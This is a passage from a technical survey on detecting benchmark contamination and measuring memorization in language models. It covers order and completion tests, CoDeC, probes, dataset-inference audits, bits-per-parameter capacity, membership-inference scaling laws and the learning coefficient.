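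The order test avoids the confound by comparing a benchmark with itself. It computes the probability the model gives to the whole benchmark file with the items in their published order, and again with the items shuffled. A model trained on the file may give the published order a higher probability because it remembers which item followed which. If the model never saw the file and the order of items is arbitrary, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles. The auditor needs token probabilities to run the test.

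The order test detects only whether a model trained on the benchmark file itself. As Braun notes, it misses items that reached the training data one at a time, in another format or in other words. It also fails if the published order carries meaning, for example because the questions get harder. In Choi and colleagues' comparison on WikiMIA, a version of the test had a correlation of only 0.08 with the share of text the model had seen, presumably because the model never saw those snippets in one file.

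Completion tests need only generated text. The auditor gives the model the opening of a question and measures how closely its continuation matches the real one, assuming that a model can reproduce the wording only if it has memorized the question. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, gave Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, the first 40% of problems from the training sets of GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH. Its developers have confirmed that they trained on both. The best of 16 continuations had an average overlap with the real text of 0.55 on GSM8K and 0.62 on MATH, where 1 is a perfect match. In nearly 40% of cases, at least one of the 16 attempts reached the right answer from the partial question.

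When Lan and colleagues reworded the problems before cutting them, the overlap dropped to 0.21 and 0.27. A close completion of a long, distinctive question is strong evidence of exposure, and OpenAI relied on such evidence when it dropped SWE-bench Verified. A failed completion is much less informative, because the studies that Fu and colleagues reviewed found that models usually recite a text only after seeing it repeatedly. Those studies also found that larger models recite more readily, as do models given a longer opening.

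### Adding similar examples to the prompt

Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC, measures how a model's confidence changes when the prompt includes another example from the same dataset. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, reason that an example helps with an unfamiliar dataset, because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall. For each of *N* items, CoDeC computes the average log-probability of the item's tokens with and without an added example. If Δ is the first minus the second, the score is the share of items for which the example hurt:

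$$S_{\text{CoDeC}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \Delta(x_i) < 0\,\}.$$

If the example lowers confidence on 850 of 1,000 items, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and found that unseen datasets can score as high as 60%. The method needs token probabilities and two model runs per item.

Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with a dataset-level AUC of 99.9%, against 78.5% for Min-K% and 89.6% for zlib. However, the unseen datasets were newer than the models, so the two groups again differed in age as well as in whether the models had trained on them.

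Two other findings by Zawalski and colleagues suggest that CoDeC measures familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular items. After they fine-tuned a model on some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its CoDeC score also became high on MMLU questions it had not seen. And when they tracked the scores during the training of OLMo 7B, the scores had largely settled after 10,000 of 477,000 steps. By then the model had processed only about 2% of its training text, so it could not have memorized items in the rest. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove a dataset was in the training data, because it can also come from training on closely related data. In a benchmark audit, CoDeC may therefore flag a model that has practiced on similar questions, and that practice could have improved the model's skill, inflated its benchmark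 score, or done some of both.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea to models that return text but no probabilities. They ask the model to predict one token at a time, with and without similar documents placed before the text, and record whether the added documents changed a wrong prediction to a right one or the reverse. The score is the share of these flips that made the prediction worse. In their example of a patent from the training data, 2 flips helped and 11 hurt, for a score of 0.85. For a newer patent, 10 helped and 1 hurt, for a score of 0.09. Only about a tenth of positions flip, so they test 16 positions per document, chosen from words that also occur in the added documents, where flips are more common.

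On 11 open models the dataset-level AUC was 95.2%, close to CoDeC's 96.1% and far above Min-K%'s 59.9%. Min-K% did much better in Zawalski and colleagues' comparison, so these numbers clearly depend heavily on the choice of models and datasets. The unseen texts were again newer than the models. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a difference in topic would not explain why relevant context makes predictions worse. That is a fair point, but their own account of the score offers another explanation. Context can only worsen a right prediction or improve a wrong one, so text that is easy to predict will tend to produce harmful flips whether or not the model memorized it.

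Lau and colleagues' audits of five commercial models were inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied in the style of an assistant instead of continuing the text, and gave the expected token at about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts that were probably in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 texts on any of the five models. They think that strong models predict common text so well that too few predictions flip, which would make this kind of test less useful as models improve.

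### Looking inside the model

Two further methods need the model's weights, because they read its internal representations of the items. The Kernel Divergence Score, by Choi and colleagues, rests on the assumption that fine-tuning a model on a benchmark changes its representation of new items more than that of items it already knows. Each item *i* has a vector *z*ᵢ inside the model, which becomes *z*′ᵢ after fine-tuning. The similarity of two items is

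$$\Phi_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2\right),$$

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With Φ′ for the similarities after fine-tuning, the score is

$$S = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Phi_{ij}}}\sum_{i,j}\left|\Phi_{ij}\,\log\frac{\Phi_{ij}}{\Phi'_{ij}}\right|.$$

If γ = 1, a pair whose squared distance goes from *d* to *d*′ adds e^(−*d*)|*d*′ − *d*| to the sum. A pair that moves from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.25, while one that moves from 0.2 to 0.25 adds 0.04. The minus sign makes the score higher when the distances change less, and a higher score should mean more contamination.

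Choi and colleagues tested mixtures with 0% to 100% seen text, in steps of 5 percentage points. The rank correlation between the score and the share of seen text averaged 0.99 on three collections, including WikiMIA and BookMIA. Part of this correlation probably comes from the difference between old and new text, because a version without fine-tuning still reached 0.68 on WikiMIA. A check on six parts of the Pile is better evidence, because the seen and unseen text came from the same sources. The correlation there averaged 0.94.

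Even so, the score only ranks mixtures made from the same pool of text. It has no fixed value that corresponds to "half contaminated". Two benchmarks may get different scores because their questions differ in subject or format, so an auditor can't easily infer a single benchmark's contamination level from its score. The score also doesn't identify which items the model saw.

An activation probe is a simple classifier trained to tell whether an item was in a model's training data from the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. One earlier probe got an AUC of 69.8% on WikiMIA but only 54.0% and 51.9% on models whose developers had added randomly chosen test items to the training data once or twice.

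In August 2026 Braun reported a more careful attempt. The probe reads the activations before the model reaches the answer, because a later reading might instead detect that the question is easy for the model. Braun also subtracted a baseline, the accuracy of probing for differences between two groups of unseen items, and tested how the remaining accuracy changed across layers.

All four comparisons of training and held-out text from the Pile were negative. Braun then tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters that had trained on 7 or 50 copies of randomly chosen items from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. One of the four tests, with 7 copies, looked significant (p = 0.0075), but both tests with 50 copies were negative, and a real effect should be easier to detect with more copies. The baseline is itself an estimate, and its uncertainty was larger than that of the quantity it was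 meant to correct. Including the baseline's uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745.

The negative result covers only small models, one benchmark with known contamination, and simple linear classifiers. Contamination could still leave a trace that such classifiers can't detect. But 50 copies is heavy contamination, and choosing the items at random rules out the confound that may explain the earlier success on WikiMIA.

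### The audit of 25 models

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tested three detectors under conditions closer to a real audit, using 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each detector had to identify which split of a dataset, training or test, a model had trained on.

CoDeC, LLM Dataset Inference and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference all need token probabilities. LLM Dataset Inference combines several likelihood scores and tests whether a suspect set scores as more familiar than a reference set. It assumes that the model was not trained on the reference set and that the two sets are otherwise of the same kind. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a language model to write the reference set, then checks whether adding likelihood scores helps distinguish real from synthetic text better than the wording alone does.

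Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. The table totals the results for each detector and counts "uncertain" as wrong, as Zarzecki and colleagues did.

| Detector | Pile text, Pythia models | Benchmarks, OLMo 2 | Medical and Polish models | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested | 25 of 47 |
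| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |

The totals don't show how the detectors failed. CoDeC flagged every Pile sample, seen or unseen, so it was right half the time. On OLMo 2, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 13 of 15 right while answering "not trained on" in all cases but one. The models in that experiment had trained on only one of the splits, the GSM8K training split, so a detector that always answered "no" would have got 15 of 18 right and beaten both of its rivals.

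LLM Dataset Inference did well on the Pile, where seen and unseen text came from the same sources. On OLMo 2, it correctly flagged the training split of GSM8K for all three model sizes. But it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and the reading test DROP for all three sizes, although the models had not trained on either. It most likely detected a difference in difficulty or style between the official training and test splits. It missed the training split of the exam benchmark MedQA for all seven medical models, although they had trained on it.

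Post-Hoc Dataset Inference worked poorly with too little data. When its generator was trained on only 2,000 texts, a classifier could usually identify the generated text from the wording alone, with AUCs of 79% to 90%, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. When the generator was trained on nearly all of one part of the Pile, the AUCs fell to between 51% and 57% and the number of correct verdicts rose to 23. Few benchmarks contain anywhere near that much text.

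Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. But an auditor who doesn't already know whether a model is contaminated can't tune a detector on it. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using LLM Dataset Inference only with a truly comparable unseen set, and CoDeC only for comparing many models on one dataset.

### Reasoning models

Contamination is harder to detect in models that write out long reasoning before answering, because the auditor has the benchmark's questions and answers but not the reasoning texts used in training. Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten detectors on such models in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (October 2025). They trained models on a random half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, and kept the other half for comparison. The random split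 prevents differences in topic and date from confounding the comparison.

Contamination raised the average score of a model based on Qwen2.5-7B from 38.4% to 47.2%. Some detectors worked fairly well at that point, with likelihood tests such as Min-K% at an AUC of about 73% and a reference-model test at 89%. After a later stage of training, the AUCs dropped toward chance, but more than half of the score inflation remained. The contaminated model scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model that had gone through the same stages.

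Wang and colleagues also contaminated finished reasoning models as the last step of training. Scores rose sharply, but almost all the detectors stayed near chance on every benchmark. The models had become more confident on both the held-out questions and the ones they had trained on, much as Olmo 3 improved on both halves of MuSR, so there was little difference in confidence for the detectors to pick up. For reasoning models, a negative result from these detectors is therefore very weak evidence that a score is sound.

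Lan and colleagues' probe, published in May 2026, tests whether a model has memorized answers rather than wording. It makes the model answer without any written reasoning and compares its accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on altered twins. For example, one question asks for the average number of pages per book in a stack of 6 books that is 12 inches thick, at 80 pages per inch. Its twin has 5 notebooks in a 15-inch stack, at 90 pages per inch. Lan and colleagues assume that a model that has memorized the original answer will get the original right without reasoning, but not the twin. The basic version needs only the model's answers.

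| Model and questions | Trained on them? | Originals | Reworded originals | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | Yes | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | Yes | 53.1% | 47.1% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | Yes | 29.8% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | Yes | 37.1% | 30.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | No | 23.5% | not tested | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | No | 16.0% | not tested | 21.5% |

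GSM1K is a newer set of problems written to resemble GSM8K. There was no positive gap on GSM1K, which suggests that the twins aren't generally harder than the originals, but DeepSeek-Math scored 5.5 points higher on the twins, which shows how noisy the comparison is. Lan and colleagues also trained two models on reworded versions of half of a question set. On that half, the models did about 9 points better on originals than on twins. On the other half, the gap was 1 to 2 points.

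Lan and colleagues convert each gap into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1, which they present as a measure of how severe the contamination is. They start from the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no contamination. For *p* below about 0.37, the confidence is *B*/(*B* + 1), with

$$B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}.$$

A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71, and 0.01 gives 0.89. These are upper limits, because *B* is the most strongly the data can favor contamination, and they assume contamination was as likely as not before the test. For a given gap in accuracy, the p-value shrinks as the number of questions grows, so even a small gap on a large benchmark can give a confidence near 1. The size of the gap is a better guide to how much the model has memorized.

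Even that gap doesn't measure how much memorization inflated the published score, because models earn that score using written reasoning. Lan and colleagues report that with written reasoning, accuracy on originals and twins was statistically indistinguishable, and take this to show that the two are equally hard. If they are, the memorized answers added little to the ordinary score, because the models could solve most of those problems anyway. The 18-point gap for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH would then reflect clear memorization that barely inflated the score. Measuring inflation requires comparing ordinary scores on old and new questions, as is done with fresh test sets and the statistical test ConStat.

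## Counting the bits a language model memorizes

The detectors described so far produce scores with no natural unit. An auditor can't tell from a Min-K% score of −6 how much a model has memorized, or whether that is a lot for a model of its size. A count in bits would be more useful, because the auditor could add up the counts for many texts and compare the total with how much the model can memorize.

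Earlier researchers mostly measured memorization by counting the texts a model recited, as in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). But a model can also complete a predictable text it has never seen. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that excludes the predictable part of a text.

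### From probabilities to bits

A language model can work as a compression program. If the sender and the receiver both have the model, the sender can encode a text in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the whole text. Morris and colleagues define the unintended memorization of a text *x* as the number of bits the model saves beyond what a reference model already saves:

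$$\text{mem}(x) = H(x \mid \text{reference}) - H(x \mid \text{reference, model}).$$

Here *H* is the length of the shortest description of *x* for a receiver who has whatever stands after the bar. No procedure can find the shortest description in general, so they estimate both terms from losses. The first is the reference model's loss on the text. For the second, the receiver has both models, and the sender uses whichever gives the text the higher probability:

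$$\text{mem}(x) \approx -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{ref}}(x),\, p_{\text{model}}(x)\}.$$

The estimate is zero whenever the reference model predicts the text at least as well as the model does.

Morris and colleagues use 2¹⁰⁰ to show why the choice of reference model matters. The answer, 1,267,650,600,228,229,401,496,703,205,376, has 31 digits. If the model under test gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99, its code for the answer is 0.45 bits long. A reference model that can't do arithmetic might give each digit a probability of 1/10, for a code of 103 bits, and the formula then gives about 102.5 bits of memorization. A reference model that can do arithmetic might also give each correct digit a probability of 0.99, and the formula then gives zero for the same model under test.

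### How much a model can hold

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so any bits a model saves in encoding a training string must come from memorization. The true probability of every string is also known exactly, so no trained reference model is needed.

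The models memorized small sets of strings almost completely. With more strings, the total number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters reaches its limit at about 5,100 strings. The whole study covered hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the extra bits therefore held no memorized data.

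The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the experiment on a different family of small transformers, with random labels instead of random strings, and finds about 0.78.

How much a model memorizes also depends on how often it sees each fact. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which a model stored 2 bits per parameter when it saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit per parameter when it saw each fact 100 times.

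### What happens with real text

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text from a public collection called FineWeb, after removing all duplicates. With little text, the models memorized as much as they could hold. Once the text contained more information than a model's capacity, unintended memorization fell and the model began to generalize. A likely reason is that a full model can lower its loss further only by using patterns that many texts share. Morris and colleagues first called this change "grokking", a word they dropped from the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*

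The researchers also gave the models the openings of texts to see whether they could recite the rest. Models trained on small sets completed many training texts exactly. Models trained on large sets completed training texts no more often than unseen texts, so their remaining successes came from the texts being predictable. Counting every exact completion as memorization would have overstated how much these models memorized.

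### A scaling law for membership inference

The less capacity a model has for each training text, the harder it should be to tell seen texts from unseen ones. Morris and colleagues measured this with a simple loss test and graded it by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that the model had really seen with the share of seen texts that the test flagged. A perfect test scores 1, and coin flips on an even mix score 0.5. For *N* training texts of 64 tokens and a capacity of *C* bits, this form of their law reproduces their predictions:

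$$F_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + 1.34\,\sigma\!\left(1.13 - 120\,\frac{N}{C}\right)\right],$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1.

They fitted the law to small models and checked it on two models of the sizes used for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. For each, they chose three training sets that the law predicted would give scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55.

| Capacity per text | Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters |
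|---|---|---|---|
| 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The law predicts detection well at both ends of the curve and overestimates it in the middle, where the curve is steepest. Developers now commonly train models on more than 100 tokens per parameter, which leaves at most 2.3 bits of capacity per 64-token text. The predicted F1 is then 0.50, so the loss test should do no better than chance on an average training text. This fits the near-chance results that Fu and colleagues got on pretraining data.

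The prediction applies only to the simple loss test. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) explains that this test confuses easy texts outside the training data with texts in it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) instead trained 128 reference models on random halves of the data. They then compared a text's loss with its usual loss in reference models that were and weren't trained on it. On models trained for one pass on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, this test reached AUCs between 54.7% and 69.9%. These models therefore retain some trace of individual texts, but detecting it took far more training than an auditor could do for a large model.

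### Why benchmark items may not be average

Morris and colleagues removed duplicates, so their law doesn't cover a benchmark item that appears on many websites. Repetition makes a large difference. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 62.0% to 74.4%.

Wei and colleagues varied the number of copies of MMLU questions in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on about 60 tokens per parameter, a ratio at which the law predicts that the loss test performs at chance on text seen once. The test's AUC was 52.9% for questions with one copy, 62.8% for 4 copies, 85.7% for 16 and 100% for 64. The law is therefore roughly right for single copies but would be badly wrong for a widely copied benchmark.

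A model may memorize a benchmark item even if the item appears only once in its training data. The texts that Morris and colleagues' models memorized most contained rare words, and many benchmark questions contain unusual names, numbers or code. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large models can memorize a random binary sequence after seeing it once, and that models memorize new sequences faster after practice on others like them. In Wei and colleagues' models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks.

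### The size of an answer key

An answer key for 1,000 four-option questions takes at most 2,000 bits, or two bits per question. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 25 billion bits. The key would fill 0.000008% of that, the capacity of about 560 parameters. Yet it could raise a score from 25% to 100%.

The model would also have to recognize the questions. Even at a generous 300 bits per question, the total would be only about 0.001% of capacity. The measurement error is far larger. The difference between 3.51 and 3.83 bits per parameter is more than 2 billion bits in a model of this size, a million times the length of the answer key.

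Measures of the whole model, such as total memorized bits or how far its weights compress (covered in a later section), therefore have no realistic chance of revealing a leaked answer key. A model that has used all its capacity will look the same by these measures whether it has memorized all of the benchmark or none of it. Unintended memorization is more promising because an auditor with a suitable reference model can compute it for a single item.

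### Choosing the reference model

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.9, and would have given it 0.6 if it had never trained on that question. The true saving is log₂(0.9/0.6) = 0.58 bits. The table shows the saving the formula gives with four reference models.

| Reference model | Probability of the right answer | Reference code length | Estimated memorization |
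|---|---|---|---|
| Same skill, never saw the question | 0.60 | 0.74 bits | 0.58 bits |
| No skill, never saw the question | 0.25 | 2.00 bits | 1.85 bits |
| More skill, never saw the question | 0.95 | 0.07 bits | 0 bits |
| Same skill, trained on the question | 0.90 | 0.15 bits | 0 bits |

Only the first estimate is right. The unskilled reference makes the audited model's skill look like memorization. The more skilled one hides real memorization, because it can work out an answer that the audited model had partly memorized. Similarly, if a model had memorized 2¹⁰⁰ but couldn't compute 2¹⁰¹, comparing it with a reference model that is good at arithmetic would show no memorization.

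A contaminated reference model is the hardest problem to avoid, because two models trained on the web have probably seen many of the same benchmark items. For web text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a larger collection that included the audited models' data. This overlap biases their estimates of memorization downward, though probably not by much, since each text appeared only once in the larger collection. For a benchmark copied widely across the web, the same bias could hide most of the memorization.

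Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, use the same model trained without the text as a baseline. They count a text as memorized once the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss the model ever reaches when the text is left out of training. They give the example of a German speaker and an English speaker who each learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so less of that recital is memory.

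This is the right comparison for an audit, but it requires a new training run for each text. To avoid retraining, Ghosh and colleagues use similar unseen texts instead. This works in their artificial languages because equally frequent strings have similar losses, but similar benchmark questions may not.

The choice of baseline can reverse the order in which strings count as memorized. Ghosh and colleagues tracked three strings of different frequency while training a 7-billion-parameter model. With a fixed loss threshold, the most frequent string counted as memorized first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. When the baseline for each string was instead a model trained without it, the order reversed, because the model could learn more about a frequent string from the other strings.

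Questions about facts are a further difficulty because skill alone can't supply an arbitrary fact. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides what a model stores into rules, facts that the rules don't imply, and "excess memorization" of which examples were in the training data. A trivia benchmark is supposed to reward knowledge of those facts. If the reference model lacks a fact, the tested model's legitimate knowledge of it would look like contamination. A reference model that learned the fact from other texts would avoid this, because the comparison would leave only what the tested model picked up from the benchmark item itself.

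### A language with a known best code

Researchers avoid the reference problem if they know the best code that skill alone can achieve. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) built an artificial language for which they could calculate this code in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. The language has 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence has one word from each of five categories, in a fixed order, plus a word from the sixth category at the beginning or the end.

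This allows 2 × 10⁶ sentences, all equally likely. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in its training data, needs log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits per sentence, compared with 6 log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits for a model that has learned nothing. If the average code for training sentences is shorter than 20.93 bits, the model must have memorized something about them.

The researchers trained small transformers of three sizes on half of the 100,000 possible five-word sentences. At first, the codes for both seen and unseen sentences shortened toward 20.93 bits. In the smallest model, they stayed near that length. In the two larger models, the codes for seen sentences later fell below it while those for unseen sentences grew longer, most strongly in the largest model.

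A model can memorize every training sentence and still show only a small drop in bits on those sentences. Here there were a million of them, so even a model that had memorized them all perfectly would need log₂ 10⁶ = 19.93 bits for each, just one bit less than it would need using the grammar alone.

The results also roughly fit the capacity estimate. Recording which half of the combinations was in the training data takes about 100,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the three models could hold about 7,000, 106,000 and 750,000 bits, so the smallest had far too little room and the largest had plenty.

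Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott followed single models during training, while Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of data. Wang and colleagues present their findings as evidence against the view that models memorize first and generalize only when full, but both findings can be true, because a model could learn the grammar first and still end up memorizing a training set small enough to fit. The order also depends on the task, since Nanda and colleagues' addition network memorized first.

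### Measuring memorization by the shortest prompt

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose a definition of memorization that needs no reference model. They search for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text exactly, then divide the text's length in tokens by the prompt's. If a 6-token prompt produces a 24-token quotation, the ratio is 4. They count a training text as memorized if the ratio is above 1.

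The measure passed some sensible checks. By this definition, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations, but none of the random strings and none of the sentences from news articles published after its training.

However, a short prompt can also produce a long text that the model works out rather than recalls. Schwarzschild and colleagues give "count from 1 to 1000" as an example and leave such cases aside as a gray area, because their main concern is copyright. Ghosh and colleagues object that this risks mistaking reasoning for memorization. The objection matters more for benchmarks than for novels, because a capable model can work out many benchmark answers, such as the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰. The test also can't detect a memorized one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, because the prompt must contain at least one token and the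 ratio therefore can't exceed 1. An auditor would have to test the wording of the question instead.

Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the threshold could also depend on the text. One option is to use the compression that another language model achieves on it, but this would again require a reference model that never trained on the text.

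## The learning coefficient in networks trained on modular addition

Counting memorized bits usually takes a reference model, and a suitable one is hard to find. The learning coefficient needs only the trained network and its training data. It measures how closely the weights must stay to their trained values for the loss to stay low, and a higher coefficient means a more complex solution. If a network stores a table of answers, its weights should be less free to change than if it uses a rule, so the coefficient might distinguish the two cases. Modular addition is a good test because researchers know how networks implement the rule.

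### How the room for error shrinks

If a model has a single weight *w* and its loss exceeds the minimum by *w*², the loss is within ε of the minimum when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of width 2ε^(1/2). If the loss exceeds the minimum by *w*⁴ instead, the interval has width 2ε^(1/4). The learning coefficient λ is the exponent of ε in this width, so it is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴.

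| Allowed rise in loss, ε | Width if the loss is *w*² | Width if the loss is *w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

At ε = 10⁻⁴ the interval for *w*⁴ is ten times as wide as the one for *w*², and at 10⁻⁸ it is a hundred times as wide.

With many weights, the interval becomes a volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ by how the volume of nearby weight settings with excess loss below ε shrinks as ε goes to zero:

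$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

Here *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number. In the simplest case, *m* = 1 and the logarithm disappears. The coefficient is "local" because it describes the region around one trained solution.

In an ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters, such as a linear regression, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. The allowed region then has a width proportional to √ε in each of *d* directions, so its volume is proportional to ε^(*d*/2) and λ = *d*/2. Neural networks usually have lower coefficients, because many changes to their weights don't change what they compute. If the loss depends on only eight of ten weights, λ is 4 instead of 5. It can fall further when weights interact. For the loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, λ is only 1/4, because the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero.

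The coefficient λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a point in the allowed region each time ε halves, because halving ε divides the region's volume by 2^λ. It is therefore a rate, not a total length, and can't be compared directly with Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per parameter.

### Fit against complexity

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner doesn't pick one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability and shifts that probability toward settings that fit the data. The total probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−*F*), where *F* is the free energy:

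$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n.$$

*L* is the average training loss of the solution and *n* is the number of examples. With natural logarithms the loss is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The first term penalizes poor fit and the second penalizes complexity.

Suppose solution A has an average loss 0.01 higher than solution B but a learning coefficient 100 lower. With 10,000 examples, A's worse fit lowers its log probability relative to B's by 100 nats, and its lower coefficient raises it by 921, so A is more probable. With a million examples, these amounts are 10,000 and 1,382, so B is more probable. A Bayesian learner thus accepts more complexity for a better fit as the data grow. If two solutions fit equally well, the simpler one is always more probable. With 1,124 examples, a coefficient lower by 10 makes a solution about 10³⁰ times more probable.

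The theory also connects λ to skill. For a Bayesian learner, the expected loss on new examples exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about λ/*n*. With λ = 100 and *n* = 10,000 examples, the excess is 0.01 nats. This result resembles the earlier bound for short rules, with λ in place of the description length, and is the main reason to hope that a low coefficient indicates a general method.

### Estimating the coefficient with noisy steps

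Nobody can measure a volume in a million dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the trained weights *w*\* at random and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big).$$

The average runs over weights *w* drawn with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

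The first term in the exponent makes low-loss weights more likely, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly. The second term keeps the samples near *w*\*. Without the second term, the average excess loss would be 1/(2*n*β) if the loss is *w*² and 1/(4*n*β) if it is *w*⁴. Multiplying these by *n*β gives the correct learning coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4.

To draw the samples, the program starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps:

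$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big] + \text{noise of variance } \eta.$$

Each step of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics combines a move to reduce the loss on a small batch of training examples, a pull back toward the trained weights, and random noise. A step takes about as much computation as one of ordinary training. The program records the loss along the way and averages it.

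The experimenter has to choose the step size η, the inverse temperature β, the pull γ, the batch size, the number of steps and how many early steps to discard. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important of these. If it is too small, the samples stay too close to the starting point and the estimate is too low, while too large a step size makes the estimate too high or causes the computation to diverge. If the pull is too weak, the samples can drift to a region of lower loss, which makes the estimate negative, but too strong a pull makes the samples reflect the pull more than the loss.

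The method can be accurate when used carefully. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose true learning coefficients are known. The estimates were close to the true values for networks with up to 100 million parameters. No true value was available for an image classifier, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between networks that differ in one respect.

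The choice of β deserves more attention than it gets. Theory calls for β = 1/ln *n*, which gives *n*β = 160 for the usual modular addition experiment, where the network trains on 40% of the pairs modulo 53, or about 1,124 examples. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, set *n*β to 30 on this task. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) set it to 2, after a grid search for settings at which the estimate was stable. Both set γ to 5. If moving a weight by *w* raises the loss by *aw*², the formulas above estimate that weight's contribution as *n*β*a*/(2*n*β*a* + γ), while the true contribution is 0.5 for any positive *a*.

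| *n*β, with γ = 5 | Sensitive weight (*a* = 1) | Less sensitive weight (*a* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.004 |

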